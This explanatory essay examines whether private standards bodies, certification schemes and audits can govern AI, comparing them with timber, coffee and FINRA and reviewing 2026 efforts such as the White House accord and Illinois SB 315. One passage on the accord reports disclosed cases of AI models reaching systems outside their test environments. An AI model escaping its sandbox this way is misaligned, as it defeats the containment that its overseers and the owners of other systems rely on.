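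- **Networks of labour.** Many people contribute work that the final customer never sees. In AI, they include the workers who label training data.
- **Fragmented production.** Different companies make different parts. Hollin might rent a model from one company, buy data from another and run its software on a third company's computers.

If Matus and Veale are right, an AI scheme has to create its own reasons to comply and look beyond the finished product to the suppliers behind it. They offer this research as guidance for both private schemes and laws such as the EU's AI Act.

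Later interviews support their diagnosis. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their case. They found that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards bodies, partly because their products work without common standards and they therefore had little incentive to learn the procedures.

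Ethics standards also involve disagreements that engineers cannot settle by testing. In Hendrix (2023), *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Veale says standards bodies are good at working out the shape of a plug but are the wrong place to decide who wins and who loses. For example, an American rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If Hollin's software recommends 30% of men and 25% of women, it passes, because 25 is 83% of 30. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said deploying a standard based on that rule would be illegal in Britain.

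Some AI standards, like networking standards, do become more useful as they spread. A label that records where an image came from is much more useful if other companies' software can read it. ISO 9001 had a similar advantage, since one certificate could satisfy many customers. Even if sustainability certification is a better model than networking, it may not be a very good one, given its mixed results for forests and farmers.

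### The case for following the internet's example

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are much more optimistic about private standards. They accept that these are imperfect, but argue that they should fairly be compared with real government regulation, which is too. In their view, private bodies have more technical expertise, adapt faster and work more easily across borders.

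Mueller and Yoo take most of their evidence from earlier digital technologies. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. In the 1990s, the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo conclude that competition between standards, and between the bodies that write them, helps good rules to win.

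They also describe how ISO lost to the IETF in a contest to set standards for computer networks. In the 1980s, ISO designed a complete architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments, but the result was too complicated. The IETF tested working versions before approving a standard, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo take this as a warning against standardising AI too early.

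This lesson is harder to apply to ethics. Engineers who run a network protocol can see whether the messages arrive, but nobody can tell whether Hollin's software is fair just by running it. Competition rewards networking standards for qualities that users notice, but among ethics standards it could favor whichever is cheapest to meet, as sometimes happened with coffee.

Mueller and Yoo concede that standards against bias impose costs without an immediate benefit to the company, and that AI depends less on global uniformity than the internet does. They expect other pressures to make up for this. Companies may adopt strict standards to avoid new laws, or because following a recognised standard could help them defend against a negligence claim. They also expect a public backlash if companies move to a more lenient standards body while campaigners write stricter rules elsewhere.

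Something close to that last scenario happened in forestry. The backlash led the timber industry to improve its easier schemes, but it was too weak to make companies choose FSC, the strictest scheme.

For ethics standards, Mueller and Yoo rely on much the same pressures as sustainability research does. Their networking examples are better evidence that private bodies can write good technical rules than that companies will follow rules that only cost them money.

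Their argument about speed applies mainly to smaller and less formal groups. They point out that SB 1047, the broader California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading American ones with much less computing. A private body could revise such a threshold more easily than a legislature. But Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop.

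### Six features compared

AI differs from timber, coffee and manufacturing in ways that could help or hinder private authority. The table separates everyday products, such as hiring software, from the most capable models, which only a few developers can build. "Easier" and "harder" describe how difficult it is to make a private rule binding.

| Feature | Everyday AI products | Most capable models | Main basis |
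|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Harder, with many sellers to check | Easier, with few developers | Reasoning |
| Buyers who can refuse | Easier where large companies buy | Harder, with scattered buyers and few alternatives | One large buyer's rules, and reasoning |
| Who suffers the harm | Easier for security, harder for bias | Harder, since the risk is spread across society | Reasoning |
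| Whether outsiders can see a violation | Harder, except where they can test the product | Harder | Expert opinion and reasoning |
| Change after the check | Harder | Harder still | Interviews |
| Gradual harm or rare catastrophe | Easier, since most harm is gradual | Harder | Reasoning, with some interviews |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit, conducted some of the interviews for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), asking experts what had worked in fields such as cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and sustainability. The paper's conclusions are general impressions, so they are weaker evidence than the studies of forests and factories.

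### Producers and buyers

A scheme for everyday AI products would have to reach thousands of sellers. CDEI reports that companies with a moderate interest in certification tend to respond to self-interest, while the least interested may need compulsory rules. A scheme for the most capable models, by contrast, could bring most of the important developers together because there are only a handful of them. Campaigners and journalists can also watch so few companies closely.

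Checking those few models could help with the rest, because many products share them and a bias in a language model can reappear in every product built on it. But a certificate would not pass down the supply chain as it does for timber. Certified wood is still certified after a sawmill cuts it, whereas Hollin could make a carefully tested model unfair by adding its own instructions or data.

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI has a buyer as influential as Home Depot was in timber. Companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models, so no single industry's leading buyers have much power over the developers. Roberts and Ziosi infer this from the structure of the market and did not measure how many buyers make demands.

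At least one very large buyer, Microsoft, requires every company that supplies it with AI systems to provide independent evidence that it meets Microsoft's AI requirements, according to the *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026). A supplier can hire an assessor to check it against Microsoft's own rules or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks the supplier's status before a deal can go ahead and blocks new purchases from suppliers that have not complied.

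This is much better evidence of authority than sellers' announcements about their own certificates, although it does not show how many suppliers Microsoft has turned away. The trade body techUK also reports, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, that purchasing teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. But many of techUK's members sell technology, and techUK gives no figures for how common the practice is.

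Microsoft's rule has a familiar weakness, because the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor's letter also cannot list any unmet requirements, so the supplier has to fix any problems before submitting it. This may lead to real improvements or put pressure on the assessor to overlook the problems.

The rule formally covers developers of large language models too. Microsoft can easily replace one seller of hiring software with another, but if it refused a model that only two or three companies could match, its own products might fall behind. A buyer's threat to leave is therefore less believable for the most capable models.

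Companies that make everyday AI products face a further pressure that timber companies mostly did not, because their suppliers can refuse to serve them. If Hollin rents its model over the internet, the developer can cut off its access for breaking the terms of use. The developer can't do this once a company has downloaded the model. For downloaded models, some developers rely on licences that forbid uses such as discrimination, but Veale points out that only the rights owner, or someone the owner appoints, can enforce them. A rejected applicant could not sue Hollin for breaking the licence.

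### Who suffers, and who can tell

Buyers have their own reasons to demand secure software, but biased hiring software mostly harms applicants. Private frameworks can still gain authority in such cases, as they did for timber, even though deforestation also harms people who never bought the wood. But somebody has to put pressure on buyers, as campaigners did with Home Depot.

A disaster caused by a very capable model could hurt its buyers along with everyone else, but a single buyer can do little to prevent one. If a model has a million customers who all spend the same amount and one refuses to buy, that customer gives up all the benefit of using the model, while the developer loses a millionth of its sales.

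People can only punish violations that they can detect. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, in a summary of research on AI certification, that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to judge how biased a model is. Suppose Hollin's software recommends 30% of men and 25% of equally qualified women. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 1,250 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the software recommended only 18% of women, about 200 from each group would be enough. A large employer has enough applications to run this test, but a rejected applicant can't run it with only their own.

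Outsiders can check an AI product more effectively when they have access to it, as Buolamwini did when she tested commercial face-analysis systems. In this respect, some AI products are easier to check than a distant coffee farm. Outsiders can test the public versions of the most capable models, but they cannot see how developers use unreleased models or which test results developers have withheld.

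Robert Gorwa, who studies global regulation, compares AI frameworks to the early labels for responsible supply chains, but he tells Hendrix that AI differs because compliance is very hard to monitor, perhaps because the systems are opaque and difficult to audit. He also doubts that the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and campaign groups, would expel a member for ignoring its guidance. He thinks AI companies aim their promises more at policymakers than at shoppers. Policymakers are unlikely to discover a broken promise by using the products.

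### Products that change after the check

An FSC certificate lasts five years, with yearly inspections, and a forest usually changes slowly enough for that schedule to work. Developers update language models so often that, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, a certificate could lose its value soon after the audit. If a developer releases a new version every three months, it will release six to twelve versions in the time ISO takes to write one standard.

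Certifying AI also poses a technical difficulty. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues explain in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* (2023) that existing methods of certifying software do not readily apply when machine learning determines how a system behaves. An examiner can read the instructions that traditional software follows, but a trained model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its contents.

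CDEI found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to expire sooner. One answer, which some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees preferred, is to certify the organisation instead of the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, so it can stay valid through many model updates, but it provides less information about any particular model.

For everyday products, quick automated tests may solve much of the problem. Hollin can repeat its bias test for every release because the test takes only an afternoon, whereas a forest inspector has to travel to the forest each time. Repeating old tests is not enough for the most capable models, because new versions may be able to do things nobody has written a test for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that British firms offering third-party assurance already struggle to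 keep pace with AI's capabilities.

Roberts and Ziosi therefore advise the traditional standards bodies to concentrate on established problems and work with faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, on the newest problems. This seems sensible, though it leaves the riskiest models to the groups with the least experience in making companies comply.

### When the harm is rare

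Deforestation happens every year, so researchers can compare certified forests with uncertified ones and campaigners can complain about the results. Much of the harm from everyday AI products also recurs and can be measured. A biased hiring system, for example, makes many unfair decisions, and someone with enough data can count them.

When certification is meant to prevent rare disasters, years without one are weak evidence that the checks are strict. Suppose strict checks would keep the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, and lax checks would let it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% under strict checks and 90% under lax ones. Someone who initially thought strict and lax checks equally likely would still see about a 48% chance that the checks were lax after ten years without a disaster. A lax certifier could therefore keep a good reputation for a long time, even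 though it had made a disaster ten times as likely.

CDEI reports that scandals have helped reform sustainability schemes, and urges the AI industry not to wait for its own. A small scandal can improve a coffee label with little harm to the public, but with the most capable AI models, the first serious failure could be the catastrophe the scheme was meant to prevent. Reports of near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. Aviation depends heavily on people sharing such information, but AI developers may be reluctant to share it if doing so helps competitors or invites lawsuits.

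CDEI's experts noted that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where governments impose safety rules and certificates help show compliance. The rules may not be the only cause, since both industries also have strong commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Still, these industries seem a closer match than timber or coffee for the worst risks from advanced AI.

CDEI suggests that compulsory rules could cover AI safety, while voluntary certificates could cover qualities such as fairness. The law would then apply where private pressure is probably weakest. But the people harmed by unfair software are seldom its buyers, so a voluntary fairness certificate would still need large customers that refused to buy software without one.

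## What follows for the AI safety standards bodies now being built?

As of December 2026, companies and governments in the United States are building several systems for checking AI safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint standards authority, a group of companies has set up the Appia Foundation to write test criteria, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. All three are voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028.

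Earlier private schemes suggest that the voluntary efforts will bind developers only if a law or a large buyer makes it expensive to refuse. Illinois imposes a legal duty but leaves developers to write most of what the auditors will check.

| Effort | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who pays | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own testers | Probably its members | None announced |
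| Appia Foundation (launched June 2026) | Member companies | Outside assessors | Probably members for the criteria, and assessed companies for the checks | None, unless a customer or regulator wants proof |
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Each company | The company's own staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Probably each company | Bad publicity |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Each developer, on subjects the state lists | An independent auditor, every year | Probably each developer | Breaking state law |

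"Probably" marks an inference from how each effort works.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test the most capable models before release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days in advance, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work.

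The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers and answers to a federal agency. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

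The plan then lost its federal part when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

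OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks, so the final design may differ.

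The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should keep the voluntary promises they have made. Its founders had not decided who could join or whether it would test models itself.

Testing would overlap with the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August, leading developers and the White House agreed on a broader voluntary framework for government reviews. The government kept the rules private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

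### What makes FINRA binding

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but federal law gives it much of its power:

- **Compulsory membership.** Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong.
- **Federal oversight.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.
- **Power to expel.** FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, or expel it, which generally ends its business with the public.

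FINRA's authority is mostly delegated, in Green's terms. The planned AI body would have to win followers without a mandate, and the reports mention no legal powers like FINRA's.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Federal oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
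| Strongest penalty | Expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | Not announced |
| Main source of money | Industry | Industry | Probably industry |

A voluntary body can enforce a rule only while obeying costs a member less than leaving. Suppose each month's delay to a new model costs its developer $500 million, and leaving the body would cost it $300 million in bad publicity and lost customers. The developer would accept a delay of up to about 18 days. A three-month delay would cost it $1.5 billion, so it would do better to leave. FINRA can enforce much more expensive rules because a broker that loses its membership may have no business left.

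The authority might also hesitate to expel anyone. If its three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost it a third of its budget. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it depends less on any one of them.

For a standards body, industry funding is a less serious problem than companies' freedom to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to bond issuers' payments to credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. But bond issuers could choose their agency, while a broker can't choose its FINRA examiner or withhold its fees after a bad inspection. In this respect, FINRA resembles the system of pooled fees and assigned auditors that worked in Gujarat. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members, although the Council warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

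Having FINRA does not guarantee good supervision. FINRA and its predecessor regularly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, though he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not oversee.

The power to expel may also depend on federal oversight. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not hold that power without government review. So if Congress made membership of an AI authority compulsory, it would probably also have to give the authority a federal supervisor.

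### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the short text. Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
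2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

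Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses. A signatory that lied about having an outside auditor might still face a deception case, though the accord adds no penalty.

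The third layer has the most obvious gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. The objection is sound, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter definitions. The text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) requires a company to "partner with" an evaluator, so the company could choose a firm that had helped to design its controls. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

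The accord is still more specific than many of the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Outsiders can find out whether a company has a board committee and an outside evaluator, though they will have much more trouble judging whether either is any good.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June. Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those from ISO and IEC, into criteria specific enough for an assessor to test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a system in which third parties check conformity and companies can reuse the evidence.

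Appia's specifications will come in modules, and each company will assess only the parts it is responsible for. If Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, rents a language model, the model's developer could supply evidence about the model. Hollin would then have to supply evidence only about what it added, such as its own data and instructions.

Certifying AI components separately resembles the chain-of-custody certificates that track wood from the forest to the shop, and it could save small companies a lot of money. But components that pass separately can still fail when combined, so somebody has to test the finished product too.

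Appia's 13 initial members are all companies. They include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. Some members, such as the testing company Nemko, could gain business if customers start to demand assessments.

Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, says that people deserve to know that the systems deciding on their loans, schools and jobs meet criteria that stand up to scrutiny. None of the initial members represents those people. In FSC, by contrast, environmental and social groups hold two-thirds of the votes. If Büthe and Mattli's findings about ISO also apply to Appia, the companies that joined first will shape its criteria the most.

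### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity, internal governance, and methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must update it every year and publish a transparency report before they release a new or modified model.

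The law goes further than California's by requiring an independent audit every year. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results, so the public should learn more from these audits than from those under the White House accord.

As in California, the developer decides what to promise on each subject. A developer with weak rules could therefore follow them, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

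Other states are working on rules for who may carry out audits. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bans unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, advised lawmakers on some of these measures and speaks well of them. Licensing should keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat also licensed its auditors, and many filed false reports while the factories they audited chose and paid them.

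### What the earlier cases predict

Private frameworks have tended to gain authority when companies were under attack or expected a law. That condition holds for all four efforts, since the hacking incidents led to public alarm and lawsuits. The other conditions are much less certain. The table gives rough predictions for the end of 2028, assuming no new federal law changes the incentives. They are judgements based on the earlier cases, and nobody has the data to calculate them.

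| Effort | Uptake | Strictness | Main risk of ethics-washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Its founders and a few others | Close to the founders' existing practice | Forestalling a law |
| Appia | Fairly wide among suppliers to large companies | Modest | Selective claims about a single component |
| White House accord | All six signatories, at least on paper | Different at each company | Selective claims, and forestalling a law |
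| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly every developer it covers | Whatever each developer promises | Presenting a passed audit as proof of safety |

No outside party makes membership in the Standards Authority necessary, so a developer that disliked its demands could leave and cite the less demanding accord instead. FSC survived a less demanding rival because campaigners kept comparing the two schemes in public. The authority could benefit in the same way if it publishes enough for outsiders to compare it with the accord.

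If Illinois or California accepted only auditors certified by the authority, developers could not ignore it, and uptake would probably be nearly complete within a year or two. But the audited companies would then control who could audit them. Unless the state also required a board that the founders did not control, the auditors would probably be lenient.

Appia has better access to powerful buyers because some of them are members. Microsoft already requires outside evidence from its AI suppliers and accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If Microsoft accepted Appia assessments too, its suppliers would have an immediate reason to get them, and Appia could spread as ISO 9001 did. If no large buyer accepts them by the end of 2028, Appia will probably remain a set of technical documents with few users. Either way, its criteria are unlikely to be very strict about harms to people outside the transaction,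 such as rejected job applicants, unless a law requires it.

The accord's effect depends heavily on whether the signatories agree on what counts as an independent evaluator. If they don't, all six will probably report that they have one, and customers won't be able to compare the results. The federal government could make the accord much more demanding by buying AI only from companies with audits that meet a common standard. This would give it the kind of influence over AI companies that Home Depot had over timber suppliers.

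The Illinois audits may lead developers to promise less. If auditors can judge a developer only against its own framework, most developers will pass, and their frameworks will contain fewer precise promises in 2028 than they did in 2026. Counting the numerical thresholds and deadlines in the published versions would test this prediction. If it is wrong, the most likely reason is that customers, employees or other states pressed developers to promise more. Congress could also make the prediction irrelevant by overriding state AI laws, which it has already tried to do.

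A developer could use one audit to satisfy Illinois, the accord and its own customers. This would save money, as a single ISO certificate did for manufacturers, but one lenient auditor could undermine several safeguards.

### Should the industry write its own standards?

Supporters of industry standards argue first from expertise. Hassabis argues for industry funding because the tests need skilled people and computing power that mostly belong to the developers. Trump made a cruder version of the argument, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. The field is short of independent experts. According to 李, one possible scientific adviser to the Standards Authority is Paul Christiano, who already sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

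Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them help design a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept, since they earn the profits while other people bear some of the harm.

Speed is another argument for private standards bodies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete. A private body could revise its tests in weeks if its members agreed.

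There is also no federal law for an industry standard to replace. Congress is deadlocked, so the realistic alternative may be a mixture of state laws and each company's own policy. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but accepts that it leaves questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg said much the same as Amodei.

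Critics worry about who will control the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome.

His concern is reasonable, because even a well-meant rule can favour large companies. If a full safety evaluation costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

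A standard might also require developers to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, could not comply because they cannot recall copies from other people's computers. Safety is a good reason for such a rule, but the rule would also shut out some of the founders' competitors, and outsiders could not easily tell whether safety or competition had mattered more.

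The Standards Authority is not currently expected to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in its first round. These companies would escape its demands at first, but might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Lawson and Cashore's research on forestry suggests that companies in this position are likely to resist or set up a rival.

Other critics reject self-regulation altogether. In May 2026, when the White House was considering government oversight of testing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the move as recognition that Big Tech "cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough.

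The order of events in Washington is the strongest evidence that industry standards could delay a law. The White House first considered a public-private regulator, then asked the companies to agree among themselves, and ended up with a voluntary accord. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

The accord may not have caused the delay, since Trump opposed new rules before anyone signed it and Congress was already deadlocked. The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a legislature proposes to make the four layers compulsory, the signatories' response will be good evidence of why they signed.

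### How to design the checks

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring software, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. SB 315 could have a similar weakness, because it focuses on catastrophic risks and would do nothing about Hollin's bias against women.

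The same organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even a well-run assessment may not measure what the assessor intends. People use a general-purpose model in ways that testers did not foresee, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A compulsory standard could therefore lock in poor tests, which is a reason to review the tests often and publish how assessors ran them.

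*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It supports letting developers design their own safety practices, provided they disclose their evidence and the government can verify it. This would produce evidence for better laws later. The results depend heavily on early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, which matters because the approach relies heavily on trusting developers.

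Requiring more detail in frameworks could prevent the weakness predicted for Illinois. If a state requires developers to name their tests, set a threshold for each and specify what happens when a model crosses it, auditors can check whether developers meet those specific commitments. With only general descriptions, auditors can confirm little more than that a developer has a procedure. Developers could still set very high thresholds, so regulators would also need the power to reject frameworks that are too weak.

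Evaluators' access to models also needs a legal basis. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that evaluators currently see models at the developer's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. It warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be sensitive. Governments might classify those findings, so the public would need some other assurance that developers had acted on them.

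The Council mainly recommends separating three jobs: defining what "safe" means, building shared tools for testing, and evaluating models. Industry could pay for the tools, but no money from AI companies should influence the definitions. The Standards Authority, as reported, would instead combine these jobs in a body founded by three developers, which would write the standards, certify the auditors and perhaps run the tests. Its founders could still hand the certification of auditors to an independent body before the launch, and they would lose little by doing so unless they wanted to influence the audits.
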